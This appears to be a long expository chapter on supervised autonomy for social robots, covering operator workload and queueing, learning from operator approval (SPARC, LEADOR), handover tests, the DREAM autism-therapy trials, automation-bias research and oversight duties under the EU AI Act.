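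The robot used hand-written rules, rather than a calculated confidence value, to detect signs of trouble and call the operator. For example, it called if a visitor twice failed to answer its offer of directions, if it had given directions three times in a row, or if it heard a phrase such as "That's not right". The operator then chose the robot's actions until the visitor left.

The robot gave correct directions to 29.9% of 77 visitors when it worked alone, and to 68.1% of 91 visitors when it could call the operator. Visitors also found the assisted robot more natural and felt that it understood them better.

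The operator was in control for 57% of the time during conversations (11,527 of 20,078 seconds). The share for the whole trial was 25%, because that total includes the hours when nobody was talking to the robot.

The researchers counted 85 situations in which the robot needed help, such as when a visitor stood looking at it in silence for ten seconds. The robot called the operator in 72 of them, or 84.7%, but only 32 of the calls came within ten seconds. Some visitors left before the operator took over, which was the main reason directions still failed. The robot also made 23 unnecessary calls.

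Speech recognition caused the mistakes that were hardest to detect. The software had recognised over 90% of words in the laboratory, but it correctly interpreted only 21.3% of the sentences it picked up at the station. The rules made the robot call for help if the software recognised nothing, but if it mistook one destination for another, no rule was triggered and the robot gave the wrong directions. A confidence threshold would also miss this error if the software assigned high confidence to the wrong word.

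### One operator, several robots

At 25% of the operator's time per robot, four robots like the one at the station would keep one person fully occupied. In practice the limit is lower, because some requests arrive while the operator is busy with another robot.

Suppose each robot makes a request every two minutes on average and the operator needs 20 seconds to handle it. Each robot then takes up 20/120, or one sixth, of the operator's time, so six robots fill it completely. With four robots, the operator is busy for *ρ* = 4/6 of the time. In the simplest queue model, the average wait before the operator responds is

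*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × 20 s = 2 × 20 s = 40 s.

The model assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, that handling times follow an exponential distribution and so vary widely around their average, and that one operator takes requests in order and switches between robots instantly. If every request took exactly 20 seconds, the average wait would be half as long.

The model also lets a robot make new requests while it is still waiting for an answer to its last one. A more realistic version assumes that a waiting robot makes no further requests, and that it next needs help an average of two minutes after the operator has finished with it. The waits are then much shorter:

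| Robots | Share of the operator's time in the simple model | Average wait, simple model | Average wait if waiting robots make no new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 10 s | 3 s |
| 3 | 50% | 20 s | 6 s |
| 4 | 67% | 40 s | 11 s |
| 5 | 83% | 100 s | 16 s |
| 6 | 100% | Grows without limit | 23 s |

Even the average wait of 11 seconds is too long for a conversation. With four robots, the operator answers about six in ten requests at once, but the rest wait 26 seconds on average. An arm can hold a coffee pod for 40 seconds without harm, but a passenger with a train to catch will walk away. Visitors at the station complained about slow replies, and in the Furhat study even much shorter silences went with lower ratings.

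Switching between robots also takes time, because the operator has to find out what the conversation is about. If this adds ten seconds to each request, four robots are enough to fill the operator's time in the simple model. Hoque and colleagues include this delay in their measure of the operator's burden, *C* × (*L* + *I*), where *C* is the number of interventions, *L* the time lost in switching and *I* the average length of an intervention. If each switch takes ten seconds, ten five-second interventions take 150 seconds in total, while two 25-second interventions take 70.

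In the ThriftyDAgger study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game between the robots' requests for help. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks and the person found 33 pairs of cards. With the next best method in which the robots ask for help, they completed 5.1 tasks and the person found 21 pairs. When people had to watch all three robots and decide when to step in, the robots also completed 5.1 tasks, and the people had no time for the game.

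### Deciding who gets help first

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied how to divide a few operators among many robots. The software gives each robot a priority score and sends the next free operator to the robot with the highest score. In the paper's own version, stuck robots come first, then unsure robots, then robots at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, however, stuck robots wait so that operators can spend their time on demonstrations.

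In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, this method achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as the alternatives. But the supervisors were trained programs, assumed to understand every situation perfectly and lose no time switching between robots. With four real arms and two people, the advantage was small. Hoque and colleagues think one reason is that people choose freely between equally good actions, so the robot's uncertainty doesn't always mean it needs help.

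For social robots, urgency depends largely on whether a person is waiting. In a shopping arcade, Glas, Kanda and Ishiguro tested a priority model that treats conversation as needing real-time help and navigation as able to wait. A robot can stand still for a minute if it is lost, but not if someone has just asked it a question. If all requests take about equally long, though, serving the urgent ones first makes the others wait longer and doesn't shorten the average wait.

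An operator can follow only one conversation at a time, so two visitors who speak at once create a conflict that no priority rule can remove. *Teleoperation of Multiple Social Robots* (Glas, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) uses "proactive timing control" to prevent such conflicts. Conversations often follow a pattern, so it is possible to predict when a robot will need the operator. For example, a station robot will probably need help just after it asks "Where are you going?", so it can talk about the new shopping centre first if the operator is busy. When the visitor has already asked something, Shiomi and colleagues suggest a filler such as "etto", Japanese for "well...". A filler might cover a wait of a few seconds, but not one of 40 seconds.

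The cost rule can also account for the queue. When other robots are waiting, a request delays them as well as the robot that makes it. If this makes a request four tenths as bad as an error, rather than one tenth, the threshold falls from 90% to 60%. A robot that is 70% sure should then act alone, or choose something safe that needs no operator, such as asking the visitor to repeat the question.

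## Reducing human control over time

A confidence threshold determines whether the robot or the operator makes a particular decision. Designers usually also hope that the operator will have less to do overall as the robot is used over several weeks. The operator may press fewer buttons, pay less attention or lose the power to overrule the robot, and any of these can happen without the others.

### Inputs, attention and authority

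If a robot tutor's proposals improve and the operator passively accepts the good ones, the operator presses fewer buttons but still has to judge every proposal before its countdown ends. In their 2015 paper on SPARC, Senft and colleagues claim that the method reduces physical interventions but not the attention the operator has to pay.

A robot can also need less of the operator's attention while the number of inputs stays the same. If the robot saves its proposals for the end of each round of the game, then sounds a tone and waits for consent, the operator answers as many proposals as before but can help another child during the round.

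An operator's authority can also shrink without any reduction in workload. If an operator has never cancelled a greeting, a designer might remove the option. The operator presses as many buttons as before and still has to watch for everything else, so nobody notices the loss until the robot cheerfully greets a crying child. Operators can also lose authority when the buttons stay the same. If the robot acts after a two-second countdown, an operator who needs three seconds to judge a proposal cannot decide in time to cancel it.

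In the autonomous sessions of the school study, the teacher's inputs, attention and authority all ended together. In the autonomous sessions at the gym, the fitness instructor let every proposal go ahead and so gave no inputs, but he stayed near the treadmill and could still help a runner in difficulty.

### The 2015 experiment

Senft and colleagues tested whether learning reduces the operator's inputs. Ten members of a robotics research group supervised a NAO robot during a game in which a child sorts pictures of faces into happy and sad. A second NAO played the child, so that every supervisor faced the same partner.

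The child-robot was controlled by two hidden numbers, its engagement, which determined how often it moved a picture, and its motivation, which determined how often it was right. Both fell if the tutor did nothing. Prompts raised engagement and suitable feedback raised motivation, but praise for a wrong answer could lower both. Too much encouragement could frustrate the child-robot and sharply lower its engagement or motivation, so a supervisor could not succeed by prompting all the time.

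The tutor could prompt, praise, give supportive feedback after a mistake, or wait. It proposed one of these actions two seconds after each move by the child-robot, or after five seconds of inactivity. The supervisor then had three seconds to choose a different action, and could not act at any other time.

Each person supervised two ten-minute sessions. In one, a small neural network learned from the supervisor's decisions, retraining on all of them after each new decision. In the other, the robot made random proposals. The researchers randomized which robot each person supervised first.

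| Order | Session | Proposals | Share replaced | Child-robot's score (right minus wrong) | Lightness of workload (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning robot first | 1 | Learned | 0.31 | 29.4 | 4.6 |
| Learning robot first | 2 | Random | 0.68 | 38.0 | 3.6 |
| Random robot first | 1 | Random | 0.50 | 24.3 | 3.8 |
| Random robot first | 2 | Learned | 0.46 | 34.8 | 5.4 |

Learning seems to more than halve the replacements in one order and make almost no difference in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the second group includes zero (−0.03 to 0.13).

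Practice probably explains the discrepancy. The child-robot scored about nine or ten points more in the second session whichever robot came first, so the supervisors had evidently worked out a strategy. Supervisors who know what they want also replace more proposals. If each of the four actions is equally likely, a random proposal matches a supervisor's choice one time in four, so a supervisor who always had a firm preference would replace 75% of random proposals. Practised supervisors came close to this, replacing 68%, while beginners replaced only 50%, presumably because they were still finding out what the actions did.

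Supervisors replaced 31% of learned proposals and 50% of random ones in their first session, and 46% and 68% in their second. Comparing sessions in the same position removes the effect of practice, and shows that learning lowered the share of proposals replaced by 19 to 22 percentage points. Practice raised it by 15 to 18 points. When the learning robot came first, the share rose from 31% to 68%, because the switch to random proposals and the extra practice both increased it. When the learning robot came second, the effects of learning and practice almost cancelled out, and the share fell only from 50% to 46%. These comparisons are between different people, though, with only about five in each group if the ten split evenly.

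Supervisors rated the workload as lighter with the learning robot, whether they used it first or second. Ratings improved more, from 3.8 to 5.4, in the group that replaced almost as many learned proposals as random ones, so the number of inputs is evidently a poor guide to how demanding the work feels.

Random proposals are also a poor substitute for ordinary Wizard-of-Oz control as a baseline, because they create work. A remote operator who wants the robot to stay silent normally does nothing, but a supervisor in this experiment had to select "wait" whenever the robot proposed anything else.

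Suppose there are 100 occasions to act, and the operator wants the robot to do something on 60 of them. Remote control takes 60 presses, random proposals take 75, and the learning robot takes 31 to 46 at the replacement rates in the experiment. But if the operator wants the robot to act on only 30 occasions, remote control takes 30 presses and the learning robot may save none. A robot that always proposed "wait" would have been a fairer comparison, because it would have reproduced remote control on the same screen.

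### Ways to withdraw approval

DREAM, a European project on robot therapy for autistic children, funded the experiment. Its report *D6.3 Deliberative Subsystem* (2019) outlines how SPARC should develop, with the operator's workload starting high and then falling while the robot performs well throughout. The acceptance counts in the school study stayed flat, so designers cannot rely on the workload falling by itself. At some point, somebody has to decide that certain actions no longer need approval.

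Designers can give the robot control of one type of action at a time. At the gym, for example, the researchers could have let the robot coach choose its own tone for running and walking instructions, which the instructor had come to accept every time, and still required the instructor's approval for its other actions. This approach works well when some actions are riskier than others. However, actions that are harmless separately may not be harmless together. For example, a robot that can encourage and praise without approval might do both at once.

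Designers can also remove the need for operator approval one user at a time. This happened in effect at the gym, where the robot worked alone only with runners it had already coached. A new runner would start with the operator approving every action, which protects the people the robot has the least data on. Familiar users also change, though, and by the ninth week the runs were longer than any the robot had coached before. At a train station, where most passengers meet the robot only once, this method would never let the operator stop approving actions.

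A third approach is to gradually lengthen the time the robot acts between checks. DREAM promises robots that can work autonomously "for limited periods under the supervision of a therapist", according to its project description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database. When the operator doesn't have to approve each action, the robot can reach the situations that follow its own mistakes, and the operator can see how it copes. Regular checks still limit how far an error can spread. If the operator puts everything right at each check, the policy with a 1% error rate that never recovers by itself makes about 2.1 wrong decisions in a session of 40 with a check after every ten, 3.9 with a check after every 20 and 7.2 with no check until the end.

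The school study ended human control in one step. The researchers removed the teacher and, as Winkle and colleagues report, turned off the learning algorithm. This is the cleanest method for an experiment, because every child in the autonomous group interacts with a robot running the same policy. It is also the riskiest of the four for everyday use, because nobody is there to correct the robot's mistakes when it first acts alone.

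### Who decides, and how control comes back

LEADOR leaves the decision to reduce human control to the domain expert. Winkle and colleagues stress that the expert can resume teaching later if the robot needs it or starts working with more vulnerable people.

An expert's judgement that a robot is ready to act alone is hard to check against the proposals they accepted and rejected during teaching. In both the school and the gym, the experts were still rejecting many proposals when teaching ended, yet they judged the robot's behaviour favourably once it acted alone. Perhaps many of the rejected proposals were acceptable, or perhaps people are more lenient when they cannot reject an action. Winkle and colleagues ask whether the experts would have objected afterwards to the same actions if they had been unable to reject them.

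The person teaching the robot may also adjust their teaching to prepare for handing over control. The psychology student who stood in for a schoolteacher noticed that the robot rarely started certain actions, so she used them more often towards the end to make sure it would perform them. This was sensible, but it meant that her late demonstrations reflected what the robot lacked as well as what the child needed.

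Whoever decides when to reduce human control should write down the conditions for doing so before looking at the results. An operator may be reluctant to give up control, as Winkle suspected of the instructor, while a manager who wants to save staff time may be too eager to reduce it.

Taking control back can mean cancelling one action, requiring approval again for one type of action or suspending the robot. The gym study shows why the teaching tools should stay available. As the runs became harder, the instructor asked for a cool-down period at the end of each session. The robot had no examples of this, but the researchers added the cool-down while he was still teaching, so he could show the robot what to do. It later handled the cool-down appropriately by itself. If the change had come after a permanent switch to autonomy, the robot would have had to rely on examples from other parts of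 the session.

While the operator catches up with the situation, the robot should do something harmless, such as letting the child continue the game in silence. The operator should be able to restore approval with one press, after which only new evidence should justify withdrawing it again.

### A handover test

A simple test is to watch the robot make 100 proposals and count the errors. If there are none, the error rate could still be above zero. A robot that makes an error with probability *p* gets through 100 independent proposals without one with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

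*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

A robot with an error rate above 3% would pass less than 5% of the time, so a pass bounds the error rate at about 3% with 95% confidence.

The 3% bound on *p* holds only if the operator notices every error. If the operator overlooks half of them at random, the 3% bound applies to *p*/2, so the bound on *p* is about 6%.

| Proposals without a noticed error | Bound if the operator notices every error | Bound if the operator notices half |
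|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Even the 3% bound is not very reassuring, because it allows an average of 1.2 errors in a session with 40 decisions. When designers hand over actions to the robot one type at a time, they also need to count errors separately for each type. If only ten of the 100 proposals were hints, the error rate for hints could be as high as 26%.

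Someone also has to define what counts as an error. The fitness instructor said the robot's suggestions might differ from his own without being wrong. If every refusal counted as an error, his robot would have failed within minutes. A reviewer could separate refused proposals that were harmful from ones the operator merely liked less. The reviewer should also look for moments when the robot should have acted but proposed nothing, because a count of proposals leaves these out.

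The test is much weaker if the designers repeat it until the robot passes. A robot with a 3% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing at the first attempt. If the designers start a new count after every error, the robot is more likely than not to pass within 15 attempts, without improving. They should fix the number of attempts in advance.

The assumption that the proposals are independent fails for new users. If the 100 proposals come from five children, with 20 each, they provide a lot of evidence about those five children but very little about a sixth. If the robot works well with some children and badly with others, then even after succeeding with all five it could still fail with up to 45% of children, by the same formula with 5 in place of 100.

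A policy that is still learning is also hard to test, because every approval or correction during the test changes it. Engineers can freeze the policy, test it and release that version, as the researchers in effect did at the school when they turned learning off. The robot then stops adapting, and any later update needs a new test.

A short test is unlikely to reveal rare but serious errors. A robot that does something harmful once in 1,000 decisions has a 90% chance of making 100 decisions without doing it. To show that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000, an operator who catches every error would have to watch about 3,000 proposals, or 75 sessions of 40 decisions. It is much easier to remove the most dangerous actions from the robot's list or always require approval for them.

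### DREAM and the case for keeping the therapist

Young autistic children in therapy differ greatly, their needs change from one session to the next, and a badly chosen robot action might harm them. Esteban, Baxter and colleagues (2017), in *How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy for Children*, call full robot autonomy "currently unrealistic and not desired" for this therapy. They argue that no policy will be perfect, whereas every action in therapy should suit the treatment's goals, the situation and the child's state. They propose that the therapist set the goals and be able to override any action before the robot carries it out.

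DREAM sets three requirements: the robot's actions must be therapeutically correct at every stage, the robot must adapt, and the therapist should have as little work as possible. A policy learned from finished logs would not meet all three, because it no longer adapts. The project therefore chose SPARC. With SPARC, the robot still carries out a bad action it has proposed if the therapist misses it or reacts too late, so the project's claim that SPARC ensures the robot always performs the right action is too strong.

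DREAM's system follows scripts that therapists write in a graphical tool. A step can specify what response to expect from the child and how long to allow for it. Cameras and depth sensors around a table track the child's gaze, movements and face, and software estimates how engaged the child is and how well the task is going. The robot proposes the next step on the therapist's screen and carries it out after a delay. The therapist can start it sooner, choose another action or use an emergency stop. The design also lets therapists rule out behaviours that a particular child finds hard to bear.

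If the child loses interest, the core system relies on the therapist to depart from the script. The project's researchers wanted the robot to learn to do this from the therapist's corrections, but in 2019 the learning software was still separate from the core system. DREAM's clinical work with this system therefore provides evidence about a scripted robot with a human override, but little about robots that learn from their operators.

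In the first phase, a person controlled the robot remotely to imitate the supervised autonomy planned for later. Each child had eight sessions with the robot and eight of standard therapy, in random order. Esteban and colleagues report that the robot taught children to take turns at least as well as standard therapy did, especially children who started with weaker skills. Results were similar for joint attention, following another person's gaze or gesture to an object. The robot seemed less effective at teaching imitation.

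The project then ran a larger randomised trial in Romania, which *The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail. The researchers randomised 70 children aged three to six, nine of whom did not continue after the initial assessment. Of the rest, 30 worked with the robot and 31 with a human partner, in eight interventions covering the same three skills. The robot or person gave an instruction, waited for the child's response and gave feedback. After three failed attempts, a therapist at the side of the table helped the child.

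In the robot sessions, a second therapist sat behind the child, checked the software's interpretation of the child's behaviour and adjusted the robot's responses when necessary. The comparison group had no such supervisor, but a person took the robot's place as the child's partner. Both arrangements therefore needed two adults, although Esteban and colleagues had hoped that automation would let one therapist oversee several children.

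The most recent clinical results come from two DREAM-funded randomised trials that Daniel David and colleagues published in *Science Robotics* in December 2025. Byford reports in *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism* that the first included 69 children, who had 12 clinic sessions, two a week. The second included 63 children, who had five sessions with a portable version suitable for homes and schools. The children's average ages were 4.4 and 5.9 years, according to HealthDay's *Robot assisted therapy beneficial for children with autism* (2026). Although the numbers of children and sessions differ, the first trial may overlap with the one behind the dataset, so it is safer not to count them as independent evidence.

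In both trials, the robot-assisted sessions improved the children's skills about as much as conventional therapy did, and the children seemed more engaged. The first trial measured engagement by smiling and eye contact (The Star, *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working*, 2026). In the second, children also imitated the robot better than they imitated a person. This is encouraging for the exercise, but the therapy is meant to help children deal with people.

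The trials do not fully support The Star's headline. The results support the claim that a supervised robot can match a human partner over a few weeks, but David and colleagues had no untreated group, so some of the improvement in both groups may have come from the children growing older or from practice with the tests.

A human therapist supervised the robot-assisted sessions, so the sessions do not show how much the supervision contributed. The reasons for keeping the therapist are that a bad action could cause harm and that it is hard to prove such actions are rare enough. These reasons are weaker where mistakes are mild, as with CARESSER, whose robot adjusted its help without approval. Therapists' overrides could provide some of the missing evidence if someone recorded each one and judged what the robot would otherwise have done. If the overrides mostly prevented awkward pauses, one supervisor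 might safely look after several robots, but if even a few prevented distress, each child would still need their own supervisor.

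## Trust, oversight and responsibility

Keeping a therapist in charge protects a child only if the therapist notices a bad proposal and stops it. Operators can fail by trusting the robot too much, or by trusting a good robot so little that it becomes useless. Suppose a robot tutor makes 80 good proposals and 20 bad ones. An operator who approves them all exposes the child to 20 mistakes. An operator who rejects them all prevents those mistakes but also loses the 80 good proposals and has to run the robot by hand. Measuring an operator's judgement therefore requires both the share of bad proposals they stop and the share of good ones they let through.

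### Approving bad proposals

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. Complacency is a related lapse in which people stop watching a machine closely because it usually works.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that announced important events. When the aid failed to announce one, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. An operator of a robot tutor can make the same two mistakes, by overlooking a child who needs help when the robot proposes nothing or by approving a bad hint.

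People seem to become complacent about a machine that works steadily. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people handled two flight tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. They caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant. People with no other task detected the failures well. An operator may therefore supervise one robot adequately but do much worse with four.

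Experts are also vulnerable to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays and showed them suggested grades that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves and made some wrong on purpose.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
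|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Some of these X-rays may have been hard to grade without a suggestion. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025) avoided this problem by first collecting each pathologist's own estimate. The 28 pathologists did better overall with AI advice, but in 7% of cases wrong advice made them abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

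Training does not fully protect people against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases each with advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Those who received sound advice scored 84.9% on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%.

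People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of the company's programming agent let it act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so many had apparently moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That can be a sensible way to supervise a program whose changes a person can undo, but it is less suitable for a robot that talks to children, because an operator can't take back a remark that a child has already heard.

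Using a machine's suggestions for a long time might weaken the skills people need to oversee it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced an AI aid, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study compared different patients before and after the aid was introduced, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

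None of these people were supervising a social robot. A radiologist can look at an X-ray again, whereas an operator has only a few seconds while the child keeps playing. The errors might therefore be more frequent with robots, but we can't estimate the rate for robot tutors from a mammography study.

### Refusing good proposals

The person who taught the food-chain tutor kept refusing proposals that she considered valid, a habit from her first sessions. *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (Desai and colleagues, 2013) suggests why early sessions matter. Participants operated a remote-controlled robot that could also drive itself, and rated their trust during and after each run. Their trust changed more slowly than the robot's reliability. Early failures also reduced trust, but the questionnaire at the end did not detect this. Displaying the robot's confidence changed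 when people took control but had little effect on their trust.

Frequent unnecessary alerts can have a similar effect. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) compared warning systems that raised false alarms with systems that missed real events. False alarms did more damage because people responded less to the alarms and also relied less on the system's silence as a sign that all was well. If a robot proposes something every few seconds, its operator may learn to ignore even the good proposals.

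People seem to accept an imperfect machine more readily if they can adjust what it does. In one experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants forecast students' test results and chose whether to rely on their own forecasts or an algorithm's. Of those who had to take the algorithm's forecasts unchanged, 47% chose the algorithm, compared with about 70% of those who could alter each forecast slightly. A "not now" button would let the robot tutor's operator make a similar small adjustment, and might make her more willing to use the robot's suggestions.

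### How inattention enters the training data

Under passive acceptance, an operator who looks away gives the robot the same input as one who agrees. Suppose that, of the 100 proposals from before, the operator stops 16 of the 20 bad ones and lets all 80 good ones through when attentive, but stops none when distracted.

| Operator's attention | Proposals carried out | Bad ones among them |
|---|---|---|
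| Attentive throughout | 84 | 4 (5%) |
| Distracted for half the session | 92 | 12 (13%) |
| Distracted throughout | 100 | 20 (20%) |

The acceptance rate rises from 84% to 92% when the operator is distracted for half the session, although the robot has not improved. Someone reading the log could easily mistake this rise for learning.

A moment of carelessness can be harder to correct than an ordinary mistake because the robot learns from the mistaken approval. SPARC's published rule rewards silent approval, so the bad action gets the highest possible expected reward if the same state comes up again. Cancelling it the next time stores a reward of −1 for that state, but the two records are then equally close, and the formulas don't specify which to use.

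During the autonomous sessions, a program accepted every proposal. If the researchers at the school had left learning on, the robot would have received a reward for everything it did, including its errors.

The gym coach stored passive acceptance as 0, which made it avoid good actions. A simpler solution is to store nothing when the operator doesn't respond, so that silence neither encourages nor discourages the action. This would lose little data if the operator is active. At the gym, it would have left out only 7% of the actions that the robot carried out with the instructor's active or silent approval. Much more data would be lost with an operator who rarely presses anything, but that operator's silence is also the hardest to interpret.

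### Whether teachers know what their robot will do

An operator who can predict the robot's behaviour knows when to pay attention. Senft and colleagues claim that live teaching gives the operator this knowledge. They expect the behaviour to remain "essentially transparent, predictable and trustworthy" to the teacher because the teacher and the robot develop it together. Winkle and colleagues make the same claim for LEADOR.

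The claim is plausible, since a teacher sees hundreds of proposals, and the teacher at the school noticed that her robot rarely started certain actions. But the study did not test whether she could predict its behaviour, and its results give a reason for doubt. The autonomous robot copied the timing of her actions but not how often she used them, so she would have been wrong to expect it to encourage children as often as she did.

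Evidence from outside robotics suggests that explanations add a good deal to what people learn about a machine by correcting it. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza and colleagues, 2015), 77 people taught a program to sort messages by topic. Some could only correct the program's answers. Others could also see and change the reasons for those answers, and they scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked.

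To test whether teaching a robot helps people predict its behaviour, researchers could freeze the policy after teaching, show the teacher new situations and ask what the robot would propose in each, with "nothing" as one possible answer. They should report accuracy separately for situations where the robot's choice differs from the teacher's own preference. Suppose the two match in 35 of 50 situations. A teacher who assumes that the robot always shares her preferences will predict 35 correctly, or 70%, without knowing any of its faults. She will be wrong in the other 15, which are the situations where oversight matters. Researchers should also test someone who watched the same sessions without teaching, because any advantage might come from watching. Asking how sure each person is would show whether teachers become more accurate or only more confident.

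### Keeping operators alert

Designers can require the operator to press a button before the robot takes any risky action. This stops the robot from taking such actions when the operator is absent, but a tired operator may press the button without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested stronger measures with 199 people who made decisions with AI advice. The researchers made some participants decide before seeing the advice, made others wait for it, and showed it to others only on request. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants also liked the more effective designs less.

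A therapy robot could use the same idea before ending an exercise. The tablet would ask the therapist whether to continue before showing the robot's proposal. The therapist's answer would also give the robot a demonstration uninfluenced by its suggestion. The extra step would not be worth the time for a brief remark such as "Well done".

Planted errors address a different problem, people's tendency to overlook things they seldom see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues improved detection with short bursts of frequent targets and immediate feedback. Airport security already applies this principle by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays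 of real luggage.

If 1% of a robot's proposals are bad, planting an error in one of every 20 proposals raises the share of bad ones to about 6%. The software must refuse to carry out a planted proposal even if the operator approves it, and must keep the operator's response out of the training data. The operator's responses to planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors they are likely to miss. If an operator catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, so if they also caught seven real errors, the estimated total is about ten. With only 20 planted errors, though, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which would put the total between 8 and 15. Planted errors that are too obvious would make the estimated catch rate too high.

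Expecting traps may also lead operators to refuse more good proposals. Much of the improvement in Wolfe's searches came from people becoming more willing to report a target, which increases false alarms. The problem would be worse for operators who already distrust the robot. Because this evidence comes from people searching images, a trial with robots should measure how many good proposals operators refuse as well as how many bad ones they catch.

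Showing people the reasons for each proposal can persuade them to accept bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on the tone of reviews and on law-school admission questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance in difficult mazes if they made the answer much easier to check.

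Reasons that an operator can check at a glance, such as SPARC's circles around the relevant animals, are preferable. A fluent paragraph about the child's probable frustration takes time to read and is harder to check against the screen.

Audits can find errors that nobody noticed during a session. A reviewer could watch a random sample of the moments when the operator approved a proposal, either by pressing a button or by staying silent, without being told which. If six of 60 silent approvals turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 21%. Watching those 60 takes 20 minutes at 20 seconds each. Engineers can then delete the mistaken approvals from the robot's memory, and compare the error rates for silence and button presses to decide how much weight to give silence. This clearly benefits the training data, but a separate test would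 be needed to show whether operators pay more attention because they know about the audit. The recordings also create a privacy problem for the users.

### Who is responsible for the robot's actions

Suppose a robot tutor says "That was easy!" to a child who has struggled with a problem for ten minutes. Months earlier, another operator approved the remark for a child who had solved a problem quickly, but marked only the correct answer as relevant. The developer had left the time spent on a problem out of the robot's state and had set the robot to treat an operator's silence as approval. The current operator was watching two robots, as the school had instructed, and did not cancel the remark in time.

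In *The Responsibility Gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that we normally hold people responsible for what they can foresee and control, but that the maker of a learning machine may be unable to predict what it will do. In practice, somebody usually gets the blame anyway. Elish (2019) calls that person a *moral crumple zone* because, just as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash, a human operator with little real control absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system.

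The robot tutor's operator is an obvious candidate for blame, because the tablet had a cancel button. But how much blame she deserves depends on what she could see and how long she had to respond. If the tablet displayed the proposal for ten seconds and she had only one robot, most of the blame is hers. If operators typically need 1.5 seconds to respond and the countdown lasted one second, the developer gave her too little time to use the button. If the second robot distracted her, the school shares responsibility for asking too much of her.

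The earlier operator is harder to blame, since the remark she approved was suitable for a different child. Winkle and colleagues argue that involving experts lends the robot credibility, both during teaching and when it works alone. That seems right, but it should not make an instructor responsible for everything the robot later does. The developer decides how far the robot generalises from one decision to another, and the organisation decides where to use it.

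Good records narrow the gap. SPARC's tutor bases each proposal on the closest stored decision, so its software could identify the approval that led to a remark, along with its date and the features the operator marked. A neural network combines thousands of examples, so its output has no such single cause. For either kind of robot, investigators would also need records of the state, the proposal as displayed, the length of the countdown, the operator's response and the policy version.

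European law is becoming clearer about the manufacturer's responsibility. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts must consider the effects of a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. The rules cover physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so they might apply to a therapy robot that causes serious distress, but not to a remark that briefly upsets a child.

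### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
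- ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- stop it safely.

Another article also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. If the system continues to learn, Article 15 requires its developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Such a feedback loop can arise when a bad proposal becomes training data because nobody cancelled it.

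The Act doesn't prohibit passive acceptance or set a minimum countdown. Each action can be overridden on a SPARC tablet, but how effective this is depends on the number of proposals and the time allowed. The awareness requirement may achieve little by itself. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had learned how to evaluate AI advice, but bad advice still lowered their scores.

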